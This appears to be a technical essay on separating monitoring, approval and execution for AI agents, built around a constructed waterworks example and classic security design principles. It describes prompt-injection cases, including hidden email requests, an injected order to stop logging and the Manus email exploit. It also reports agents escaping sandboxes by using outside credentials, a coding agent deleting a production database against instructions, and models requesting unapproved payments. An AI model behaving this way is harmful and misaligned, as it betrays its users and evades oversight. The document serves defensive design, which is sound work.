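# Separation of duties for AI agents: splitting monitoring, approval and execution across separate nodes

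## What is split, and against what

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may handle a sensitive task from start to finish. A cheque that needs two signatures is a common example, and accountants relied on the rule long before computers. For AI agents, it means running four jobs on separate nodes under separate control: reporting the state of the world, proposing an action, approving it and carrying it out. An intruder who takes over one node still doesn't control the other three.

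### How an agent acts, and how it goes wrong

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools. The model only produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a developer gives the model a list of operations and the form that each request must take. To call an operation, the model emits a structured request with a name and some arguments. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then makes another request or finishes. That code carries out every action that affects the outside world, and it usually holds the passwords too. A designer can put a check between the request and its execution.

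The easiest attack on such a system doesn't require breaking into it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake that material for instructions. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. An attacker can do it directly, by typing in the instruction, or indirectly, by hiding it in a document, web page or tool result that the agent will fetch while working. NIST calls the outcome of the indirect form agent hijacking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. The user wants a summary of the inbox, and the agent forwards the messages as if the user had asked for that.

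Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model fell to some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On a later benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. But Anthropic also tested the same model on coding tasks against an attacking program that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. The program got through at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, and in 18 of 40 with extra filters switched on. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, but plans for equipment that can hurt people should assume a persistent attacker. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem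 may never go away entirely.

A password or key works for whoever holds it, so a thief who has one doesn't need to fool the model. Tewari's *Agentic AI* describes a disclosure by India's computer emergency response team that AI agents under test had reached live systems at several organisations through credentials exposed in places such as configuration files and public code repositories, and that none of the organisations had noticed. Agents also pick up keys by themselves. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still a good reason to keep all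 keys out of the agent's reach.

Malware on the agent's host can do harm however the model behaves, since the attacker can rewrite a request after the model has made it and copy any key in memory. The malware can arrive with the agent's own tools, which many agents get through programs called MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that, of the MCP servers the vendor Ox Security flagged as suspicious, 16% ran code when installed or imported, and 22% showed prompt injection or tool poisoning.

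An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (Muller, 2026) cites a coding agent that reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, despite explicit instructions against destructive actions. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) notes that an agent that errs has already acted. Jing also tried to prevent such errors with a system prompt that told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. The models still let 78.1% of the dangerous operations through overall.

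### One process is one target

In this constructed example, an agent adjusts the chlorine dose at a small waterworks. The figures are only for the arithmetic and are not guidance for a real plant. The dose is the amount of chlorine a pump adds to each litre of water, and the residual is the amount left after the chlorine has reacted with impurities. The residual is 0.6 mg/L, which the operators find a little low, and the agent proposes to raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L. The plant's policy allows a dose of at most 2.0 mg/L and a change of at most 0.5 mg/L per hour. The pump also has an interlock, a limit built into the device, which caps the dose at 4.0 mg/L regardless of the command it receives.

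Suppose one program reads the sensor, consults the model, checks the answer against the policy, drives the pump and draws the operators' screen. Whoever controls that program can run the pump at 3.9 mg/L while the screen shows a dose of 1.4 mg/L and a healthy residual. The policy check can't prevent this, because the attacker can overwrite its code in memory. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, acknowledges the same weakness: if the agent's process can reach the signing functions directly, a compromised agent can bypass the policy gate.

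Combining even two of the jobs, here monitoring and execution, can be dangerous. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point describes an unnamed company whose agents searched its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers used a free-text field in their web requests to insert an order to stop logging a particular address for ten minutes. The agent mistook the text for an instruction and, because it could change the logging as well as read the logs, stopped recording them. A later hidden message told it to resume.

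An alarm inside the acting process may also come late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs emailed obfuscated code to the agent Manus, which ran the code in its own environment and only then alerted the owner. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

### Four roles

The split puts each job on its own node, meaning a machine or isolated process that runs one role.

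The *agent* is the model-driven process that proposes actions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for signing agents' requests, counts everything this process spawns as part of the agent. It treats all of it as untrusted and keeps all keys in a separate privilege domain. Likewise, the agent at the waterworks holds no key that can operate the pump.

The *observer* reads the state of the device or the world and signs the reading. The *approver* checks a proposed action against the policy and signs an approval, which permits that exact action once, before a set time. The approver can be a person, but at the waterworks it is a *policy gate*, a deterministic program that compares numbers. The gate contains no model that text hidden in a maintenance note could manipulate. The *executor* holds the *write credential*, the password or network position that allows it to change the pump's setting,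 and uses it only for approved actions.

Other designs divide the work slightly differently. Jing's four roles are a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor who reviews the records afterwards. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend their own software, applies the idea to programs by ensuring that no party both writes bytes and runs them.

### What the messages carry

The nodes exchange messages over a network where an attacker may be able to read and alter them, often through the agent itself. Four mechanisms make the messages safe to rely on.

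A digital signature lets a recipient check who produced a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which stays on its node, and anyone may have the public key that checks them. A party with its own key is called a *principal*. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that signatures also provide non-repudiation, meaning the signer cannot easily disown the message later. A signature does not show that a message is true or that the action in it is wise. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) says that it establishes "provenance, not permission". The system in that paper used HMAC, a code that both sides compute from one shared secret, so a node that can check an HMAC can also forge one. With key pairs, the executor can verify an approval without being able to forge it.

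A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. Changing a single character changes the hash, and finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible in practice. An approval that contains the hash of a command therefore applies only to that command. Jing's first version checked a hash of the agent's stated intent instead of the file about to run, so an attacker could win approval for a harmless file, swap in another and have the system execute it.

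A nonce is a number that can be used only once. The executor keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses any repeat. Without this check, an attacker could record a valid approval and send it again. If the waterworks command had been "raise the dose by 0.4", replaying one honest approval twice would take the dose from 1.4 to 2.2 mg/L, past the policy limit. The command names the final dose to prevent this, but a replay could still restore 1.4 next week, when the water no longer needs it. Adding single use to one of Jing's versions raised the share of attacks it blocked in that group of tests from 77.8% to 100%.

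An expiry time stops an attacker from holding back an unused approval until it suits him. It also keeps the executor's list short, since the executor can delete a nonce once its approval has expired. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation gateway that runs apart from the agent's host, requires both a fresh nonce and a timestamp within a set window. However, expiry times make the executor depend on its clock. Anyone who can turn that clock back can make an expired approval valid again, and the executor will accept a used one a second time if it has deleted the nonce.

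### One dose change, message by message

At ten o'clock the waterworks makes its change as follows.

1. The observer sends the agent and the approver a reading: residual 0.6 mg/L, the sensor's identity, the time and a nonce, all under the observer's signature.
2. The agent sends the approver a proposal to set the dose to 1.4 mg/L and names the reading that prompted it. The approver gives the agent's reasons no weight.
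3. The approver verifies the observer's signature and the age of the reading. It takes the current dose of 1.0 mg/L, and any other change in the past hour, from its own log, so the agent cannot misstate the starting point. The new dose is below 2.0 and the change of 0.4 is below 0.5.
4. The approver signs an approval with the hash of the exact command, a nonce and an expiry time of 10:05. The agent may carry this to the executor, since altering it would break the signature.
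5. The executor checks the signature, computes the hash of the command it has received, looks up the nonce and reads its clock. If everything matches, it marks the nonce as spent and sets the pump with the write credential. If any check fails or cannot finish, it does nothing.
6. The pump compares 1.4 with its interlock at 4.0 and changes the dose.
7. The executor sends the approver a signed receipt for its log. The observer's next readings show, independently of that receipt, whether the residual has risen.

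### The threat model

The threat model assumes an attacker who fully controls a single node. He can run any code on it, read its memory, sign with its keys, and stop it from responding. This attacker is stronger than the one in Jing, where the adversary is the agent and cannot tamper with the gate, the policy file or the records. At the waterworks, the compromised node may be the gate itself.

The result changes a good deal when the attacker also has the signing keys. Safin and colleagues gave an attacker control of the reviewing agent in their pipeline, together with the secret it signed with. Where the signed token was the only barrier, the pipeline did no better than with no defence. A separate policy check stopped every unsafe action. The test covered only 60 tasks in a single run, and the policy happened to be right about each of them, but the reasoning applies generally. Once a node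 is compromised, its signature no longer provides any assurance, so protection has to come from checks made elsewhere.

The threat model also lets the attacker use the agent, because the design never relies on the agent and injecting a sentence takes almost no effort. The attacker can therefore combine a captured observer with hostile proposals from the agent.

The number of nodes matters only if an attacker must compromise each one separately. A *trust domain* is everything an attacker gains by compromising one administrator, key, update channel or host. An observer and an approver in two containers on the same server share one domain, and *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) gives the general rule that duplicating components inside a domain adds no independent party. Even when nodes are in separate domains, a compromised executor still has the write credential, which is why the pump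 itself enforces the last limit.

The threat model excludes broken cryptography, since an attacker who can forge any signature does not need to compromise a node. It also excludes errors in the policy. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), an experiment with robots controlled by language models, the authorisation gate allowed a bad action because the written policy permitted it, then rejected the same action once the researchers had added the missing rule. If an engineer at the waterworks typed 20 mg/L instead of 2.0, every signature would verify and every hash would match. The approver could then sign repeated increases of half a milligram an hour, and after six hours only the interlock would be left to prevent an overdose.

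## Design principles from earlier systems

The four roles at the waterworks rest on ideas that computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one large computer and any of them might be hostile. They had to decide which programs could access which data. Anyone splitting up an AI agent faces the same decision, and the old principles are still good guides to how to divide the agent.

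### Keys and privileges

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. If different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

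The waterworks also has two keys, the approver's signing key and the executor's write credential, but it falls short of the principle because only the executor checks the approver's signature. An attacker who controls the executor therefore needs only the write credential. Threshold keys, which several nodes must use together to make one signature, would strengthen the approval but wouldn't fix this weakness. The pump itself would have to verify the approval for both keys to be necessary.

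Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the access it needs for its job. An accident or error then does less harm, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder give the military's need-to-know rule as an example. At the waterworks, the observer can read the sensor but can't log in to the pump. The executor's credential lets it set the dose but not raise the interlock's 4.0 mg/L cap. If one password covered both, an attacker who controlled the executor could raise the cap and then the dose.

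Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to bypass checks. If a pump has a service port that accepts commands from any laptop, the approval protocol covers only commands sent over the network.

Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of programs that remember the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A signed approval is one such remembered result. If the operators lower the maximum dose to 1.2 mg/L at 10:02, the executor can still act on an earlier approval for 1.4 mg/L until it expires at 10:05. The plant can accept that gap, shorten the expiry time or have the executor check with the approver again before it acts.

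Two of the other principles shape the policy gate. Fail-safe defaults means listing what the gate permits and refusing everything else. People usually notice a mistake in this list quickly because it blocks something legitimate, but in normal use they may never notice that a list of forbidden actions has let something through by mistake. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small, because reviewers have to read the code line by line to find errors that normal use doesn't reveal.

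### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had already described a component to do the checking. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and his panel assumed that some of them would write programs to attack it. A *reference monitor* checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each party and a column for each thing it might use. A matrix for the waterworks could look like this:

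| | Chlorine sensor | Policy file | Approval key | Pump dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | – | – | – |
| Observer | read | – | – | – |
| Approver | – | read | sign | – |
| Executor | – | – | – | set |
| Engineer | – | change | – | – |

The agent's row is empty because the agent gets its readings from the observer and can only send requests. No row contains both "sign" and "set". The matrix shows only direct access. An observer that reports false readings can still lead a correctly working approver to sign, so determining who can cause an action requires further analysis.

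Anderson sets three requirements for the checking mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and several successful break-in exercises had shown that it could not protect itself.

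A policy gate can be small enough to test thoroughly. Jing's whole governance layer, which handles general commands on a computer, has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules. Even at that size it needed testing, which found four implementation defects that no design review had caught.

For the reference monitor, Anderson also assumes that the system has correctly identified every user and that nobody can interfere with communications. When the roles run on separate machines, the signatures and nonces on the messages have to make those assumptions true.

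### The confused deputy

A check can also fail because it tests the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so it allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

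The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and nothing in its request showed which applied. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, since the directory contained other sensitive files and might gain more. The company first let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not choose it as the output.

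An agent hijacked by an email is in the compiler's position: the sender supplies the request and the agent supplies the owner's authority.

Executors can also be confused deputies. Suppose the executor at the waterworks lets the agent name the file that will hold the receipt. If the agent gives the name of the file that lists spent nonces, the executor uses its own permission to overwrite that list, and every unexpired approval becomes usable again. To prevent this, the executor should never apply its own permissions to a name the agent supplied. A signed approval works much like a capability, because it both identifies and authorises one exact command.

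### Who may hold which role

People change jobs and cover for colleagues, so a rule separating their duties has to specify what one person may do over time. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) trace the computing version of such rules partly to a business security policy that David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987. Clark and Wilson divided a process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that two dishonest employees couldn't count on working together.

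In their model, certified programs called transformation procedures make the changes to important data, and no one who can certify such a program may run it. Otherwise an accountant could certify a payment program that sends money to his own account and then run it. Similarly, an engineer at the waterworks who could both change the policy file and operate the pump could raise the limit to 20 mg/L and then run the pump up to that limit. According to Simon and Zurko, the original model didn't record who had certified a program, so the security administrator had to remember the rule and enforce it by hand. If the certifier signs each release of the code and policy, a program can enforce the rule instead.

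Under *static separation*, nobody may ever hold two conflicting roles. *Dynamic separation* lets one person hold both but restricts their use. Simon and Zurko describe several versions of the dynamic rule, which don't all give the same protection. Suppose Ana and Ben work in a payments office where every payment needs one person to prepare it and one to approve it. Ana has prepared payment 17 and Ben has prepared payment 18.

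| Rule | Can Ana approve 17? | Can Ana approve 18? | Can Ana correct 17? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | Yes |
| Simple dynamic | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles | Yes |
| Object-based | No | Yes | No |
| History-based | No | Yes | Yes |

Under static separation, an employee who prepares payments, such as Ana, can't approve any, so the office needs a third employee. Simple dynamic separation only stops her from acting in both roles at the same time, so she can prepare payment 17 in the morning, switch roles after lunch and approve it. Object-based separation prevents this by barring her from acting on the same payment twice, but that also stops her from fixing a typing error in a payment she prepared. History-based separation lets her fix the error but still stops her from approving the payment.

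The history-based rule suits most offices best, but as Simon and Zurko define it, it only forbids one person from carrying out all the steps of a task on the same item. If payments also need a separate release step, Ana could both prepare and approve payment 17 as long as Ben released it. The office should therefore specify which steps the same person may not combine.

Static separation can also fail when someone changes jobs. If Ana prepares payment 17 and the office transfers her to approving while it is still waiting, she can approve her own payment without ever having held both roles at once. To prevent this, the system has to record who prepared each payment, or the office has to clear the queue before the transfer.

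Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for human organisations. Nodes don't have to fill in for absent staff, so the waterworks can fix each node's role permanently. For the people on a small night shift, it is more practical to use a history-based rule that stops whoever enters a dose by hand from approving it.

All these rules depend on knowing when two names belong to the same party. Simon and Zurko separate duties between users rather than accounts, because one person may have several accounts. Agents make this harder because they can create other agents. Jing quotes an industry analysis, according to which people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". *L3M* prevents one way of doing this by limiting a child agent's permissions, when it is created, to those of its parent, so an agent that can't approve payments can't create a child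 that can.

Separation of duties is also a standard requirement for organisations. AC-5, the control Jing cites from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and to define access permissions that support the separation. The organisation chooses the duties itself, so it can comply with AC-5 and still split them in the wrong place.

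### Two processes in OpenSSH

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server program of OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over a network. The program has to read data from strangers, but it also has to use the server's private key, check passwords and open terminals, for which it needs superuser rights, meaning complete control of the machine. In the older design, one process did all of this for each connection, so a single programming error could give control of the whole computer to someone who hadn't logged in.

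The new design uses two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an identity that nothing else uses and has an empty directory in place of the file system. A second process, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights and responds only to requests from the first.

1. The unprivileged process asks the monitor for the numbers it needs to set up encryption.
2. It sends the monitor a hash of the exchange so far. The monitor signs this with the server's private key, which never leaves the monitor.
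3. It asks whether the user name is valid, and the monitor looks it up.
4. It passes on the user's password, or a signature made with the user's own key, and the monitor checks it.
5. If the login succeeds, the unprivileged process hands over the state of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new process with that user's rights and no others.
6. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes back a handle to it, which works like one of Hardy's capabilities.

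The monitor accepts each request only at the right stage. For example, it won't check a password before it has checked the user name. If it receives a request that the current stage doesn't allow, it shuts down. An attacker who has taken over the unprivileged process can therefore use very few requests.

After the split, about 25% of the lines in OpenSSH's own code still ran with special privileges, or 32.3% when counting the libraries it uses. Provos and colleagues estimate from this that about two thirds of new programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges, assuming errors occur fairly evenly throughout the code.

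Past security holes are better evidence. Provos and colleagues checked five against the new design. Three could give superuser rights to an attacker who had not logged in: an overflow in a function that processed network packets, a bug in the compression library zlib and a flaw in challenge-response login. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, could give the same rights to someone logged in as an ordinary user. The split would have contained all five, a conclusion based on where the faulty code ran rather than on replayed attacks. An attacker who had not logged in would have gained control of only the restricted process, and a logged-in user would have gained no new rights. Some of the holes were still unknown when the team built the split, and no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found the zlib bug.

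Splitting OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login slowed only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. OpenSSH has since made the split mandatory.

An attacker in the unprivileged process can still open connections to the local network, use up the computer's resources or send the monitor malformed requests to look for a bug. The attacker can't steal the private key but can request signatures, so the monitor's limits on when and how often it signs are important. Both processes also depend on the same operating system, and a flaw in it could let an attacker bypass the separation. The waterworks uses separate nodes to avoid this shared weakness.

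### Reading, planning and running in agents

OpenSSH keeps untrusted data away from its privileged process. CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, applies a similar separation to language models. As Jing summarises it, a privileged model works only from trusted instructions, while a quarantined model handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, enforces policies on what the system may do.

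Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay an invoice emailed this morning. The privileged model plans the steps without seeing the email: find the invoice, get the amount and account number, and make the payment. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the agent doesn't carry it out because the plan has no step for it. The sender can still put a false account number in the invoice, so the payment needs a further check, such as checking the account against a list of approved suppliers.

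*L3M* describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A program gives each report to a fresh model with no project files or network access, asks whether the report describes a particular fault, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply counts as "unclear". An attacker whose report hijacks the reading model can therefore only choose among three words, which gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the sorting agent. This limit holds only if the timing and failures of the call give the agent no further information, and the answer can still be wrong.

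A similar split can protect secrets. One agent can read private source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a second agent, which can search the web but can't see the code. If the questions always total exactly *k* bytes, the second agent's traffic can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code, however much it searches. This bound is still loose for small secrets, since 200 bytes of questions could carry six 256-bit keys. It also assumes that the agents share no other channel, such as the timing of their messages, and *L3M* doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total size of the questions.

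*L3M* bases its rule that no party may both write and run code on memory protection, where a page of memory can be writable or executable but never both. One party can edit a file but not run it, a gate approves the file's exact bytes by their hash, and another party can run those bytes but not change them. When an agent edits a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, only a human can approve the result. The approval also covers the files the Makefile includes and the scripts it calls, and any later edit cancels the approval.

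Larger builds can use two agents, a builder and a runner. The builder writes and compiles the source but has no authority to run the result. The runner receives the finished program with its hash, can't alter it, and can write only to a fresh output folder. Someone who hijacks the builder can produce a malicious program but needs the runner to run it. The separation isn't complete, because compiling can run code through build commands and compiler plugins, so the build needs its own sandbox with no network access. The hash doesn't show that the program is safe, so if nobody inspects it before the hand-off, the runner will run a malicious version exactly as the builder made it.

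### Design rules

For an agent that acts on a real device or account, these principles lead to the following rules.

1. Require two keys for the protected action, and have the device check both if it can.
2. Give each node only the access its own job needs, and give the agent no write credential.
3. Put the same check on every route to the device, including maintenance and recovery.
4. Keep the policy gate small enough to test completely and out of reach of everything it checks.
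5. Never let the executor use its own permissions on a file or device that the agent has named without approval.
6. Don't let anyone who certifies a program or policy also run it.
7. Record who took each step on each item, and count an agent and its children as one party.
8. Give untrusted text to a model without tools, and accept only answers in a fixed form.
9. Let one party write code and another run it, with an inspection in between.

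## Working out who can make an action happen

The access matrix for the waterworks lists permissions, but a party can also cause an action that it has no permission to carry out. For example, an engineer who never sends a command can cause an action by replacing the executor's software. To judge a split of duties, its designers have to trace every way the action could happen and work out who would have to take part in each.

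*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* gives a ten-step procedure for this. Wu, Wang and Zhang, who wrote it, all work for Havenlon, a Chinese security company that funded the paper and makes the system in its main case study. In outline, the steps are to name the action, list the routes to it, assign the powers each route needs to trust domains, and find the smallest groups of domains that can complete a route. For a system the size of the waterworks, this can be done by hand.

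### Naming the action and listing its routes

A *protected action* is a change of state that the designers want to control, such as the pump switching to a new dose. An approval or a command is only a step towards that change, since the pump may reject a fully approved command. The dose may also change without any approval.

A task that changes several things needs a separate analysis for each. The protected action here is increasing the chlorine dose when the water already has enough. A harmful cut in the dose is a different action, and different nodes might be able to cause it.

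Who can make an action happen also depends on the system's settings. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses agent systems by who holds authority in them, compares three configurations of the coding agent Codex. Codex can ask a human user for approval, have a separate reviewing model called the Guardian assess the action, or run with no approver. Changing one setting can therefore reduce a system from two parties to one, so the analysis should include whoever controls that setting.

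Most diagrams of a split show only the ordinary route, from proposal to execution. Wu and colleagues also include every update, recovery, override and maintenance power that the threat model allows. For the waterworks, the list might start like this:

| Route | What an attacker could do | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | Sign a false approval, or use the write credential | Approver's server; executor's server |
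| Policy change | Raise the maximum dose from 2.0 to 20 mg/L | Engineers |
| Key replacement | Make the executor accept a new approval key | Engineers |
| Software update | Install an executor that skips its checks | Software supplier |
| Recovery | Reset a "lost" write credential and keep a copy | IT administrator |
| Maintenance | Set the dose through the service port | Anyone on site with a laptop |

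Security reviews can easily overlook where some of these powers are held. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), each team writes, reviews and approves the access rules for its own service in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Anyone who can approve a change there can change what the agent may do. *AESP* limits this power by accepting a policy only if its hash matches one in a certificate signed with the human owner's key.

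Missing even one route to an action can invalidate the whole analysis, and software doesn't reliably find missing routes. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) requires the maintainer of an agent system to keep an inventory of every credential, process and network path that can produce a protected effect, and to update the inventory's version number whenever one of these changes. The prototype checks the running system against the inventory, but it doesn't discover routes that the maintainer left out.

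### From routes to coalitions

For each route, the designers write down every trust domain whose decision or power the route needs. Call this set Req(*w*) for a route *w*. A group of domains *X* can cause the action if it contains everything that at least one route needs:

Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for some route *w*

A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a group that can cause the action but could not if any member were removed. You can find all of them by listing Req(*w*) for every route and deleting any set that contains a smaller set on the list. If a rule accepts any two of three approvers, each pair counts as a separate route.

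Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an appliance that signs documents. A command domain prepares requests, and a boundary domain decides whether to accept them and makes the signatures. An administrator domain can install maintenance firmware that signs without consulting the boundary. The routes give two sets:

- ordinary signing: {command, boundary}
- maintenance firmware: {administrator}

Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal sufficient coalitions. On the ordinary route, neither the command domain nor the boundary domain can produce a signature alone, but the administrator can.

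The sets consist of trust domains, not components. In another of the paper's examples, an AI agent makes a bank transfer through a policy service, an interface and a ledger. If one organisation administers all of these and controls their updates, that organisation is the only coalition. If an independent party controls the final check and the ledger, the transfer requires both parties, even though the number of components is the same. A payment rule may require approval from two of three people, but if one identity service can reset all their credentials, that service can supply both approvals.

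Older work on separation of duties counts the users needed to complete a task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) defines a static separation-of-duty policy as a requirement that at least a certain number of users cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task. Such a policy rules out an employee who both prepares and approves payments, but if it is applied only to ordinary permissions, it misses the administrator of the signing appliance, who can get a signature without having permission to request one.

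Requiring a coalition of two can also give less protection than it appears to. When a client asks a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, for a signature, both have to take part. But if the module accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, and the client supplies all of those, the client decides what the module signs. For every check, designers should therefore ask whether a party outside it can change its rule, supply everything it needs to approve a request, switch it off, or bypass it.

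### From five domains to three

Havenlon's own product shows how an exceptional route can shrink a coalition. The product makes digital signatures with a key in a secure hardware module. In front of the module is an arbiter, a separate controller that the company's patents and white papers present as the final check. The ordinary route needs five trust domains:

1. a Linux computer that prepares the command
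2. the holder of the user's signing key
3. the holder of a cloud service's signing key
4. the arbiter, which checks both signatures
5. the secure module, which makes the requested signature.

The arbiter checks the user and the cloud service against certificates, which are files containing their public keys. It stores the certificates in numbered slots, and the Linux computer can write a new certificate to a slot by sending the arbiter a message. The message must contain a matching hash, but this shows only that the certificate arrived intact. Wu and colleagues found no separate approval, role check or issuer check along this path.

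The Linux computer can therefore write two certificates for keys of its own and sign as both the user and the cloud service. Both signatures are valid and pass the arbiter's check, so the coalition drops from five domains to three: the Linux computer, the arbiter and the secure module.

The paper stresses that the Linux computer cannot complete the signing alone. For a defender, though, a count of three domains is probably too high, because it includes every domain that has to act, whether or not an attacker controls it. The arbiter follows fixed rules, so it will accept the replacement signatures even when it is working as designed. If the secure module also signs whatever the arbiter forwards, an attacker needs to compromise only the Linux computer. The paper itself warns that treating a deterministic service as if it made a free choice overstates what an attacker needs. To count compromises,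 the designers should assume that honest nodes follow their programs and include only the nodes that the attacker has to control.

The result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company's product, but it comes from code snapshots and design documents that outsiders can't inspect, not from a shipped device. The analysis also assumes that a remote lock on the device is open and leaves out attacks through firmware replacement or the internal wiring. Including those attacks might reveal even smaller coalitions.

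### The authority cut

Coalitions cover every route to an action. A simpler measure covers only the signatures. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, consider an agent that pays a $100 expense claim when it receives proof of approval. The proof is a bundle of signed statements. The policy for an action *x* lists the sets of signers that are good enough, and the payment tool checks a proof *π* with this rule:

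Verify(*π*) = 1 if Bind(*π*) and Fresh(*π*) hold and *Q* ⊆ *S*(*π*) for some accepted set *Q*; otherwise 0

Bind checks that the signatures apply to this claim and this action, and Fresh checks their timing. *S*(*π*) is the set of different principals whose signatures are genuine, so two signatures from one principal count once. The *authority cut* is the size of the smallest set of signers that the policy accepts:

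κ(*x*) = min |*Q*| over all accepted sets *Q*

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid proof of a false claim. It is one if a single manager can approve the payment, and two if approval requires any two of three managers or both of two named managers.

The cut is a reliable lower limit only under certain assumptions. Each signer must control its own key, and nobody can forge or share one. Compromised signers will sign any false claim in the right form, but honest signers sign a false claim only if it has support. The tool has no other way to learn the truth. To stop every payment that lacks a valid proof, the tool must also check every route to the payment. The limit is no longer reliable if an attacker can replay old proofs or control the verifier.

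An action can require several signatures that all come from the same key. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, one key signs messages, grants of authority and log checkpoints, so an attacker who obtains it can forge all three. If a policy required one signature of each kind, the attacker would still need only that key to satisfy it.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), which connects security controls for agents, limits what a stolen key can do by separately checking whether the signature is valid, whether that key may play that role, and whether the step from input to output is allowed. An attacker with one stage's key can sign that stage's output but can't impersonate another stage or issue a grant. However, an attacker who steals the key that issues the original grants can issue one as broad as they like, and every later check will treat that grant as the starting point.

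### What models requested and what the tool did

Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic tasks like the expense claim. Each task had a protected action, such as making the payment, and a safe alternative, such as asking for confirmation. Each task also had two versions that differed in a hidden fact. In the expense task, the claim that the expense was approved was true in one version and false in the other. The researchers recorded separately whether the model requested the action and whether the tool carried it out.

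One experiment used 48 tasks and gave each of four models 240 cases where the claim was false and the proof invalid.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

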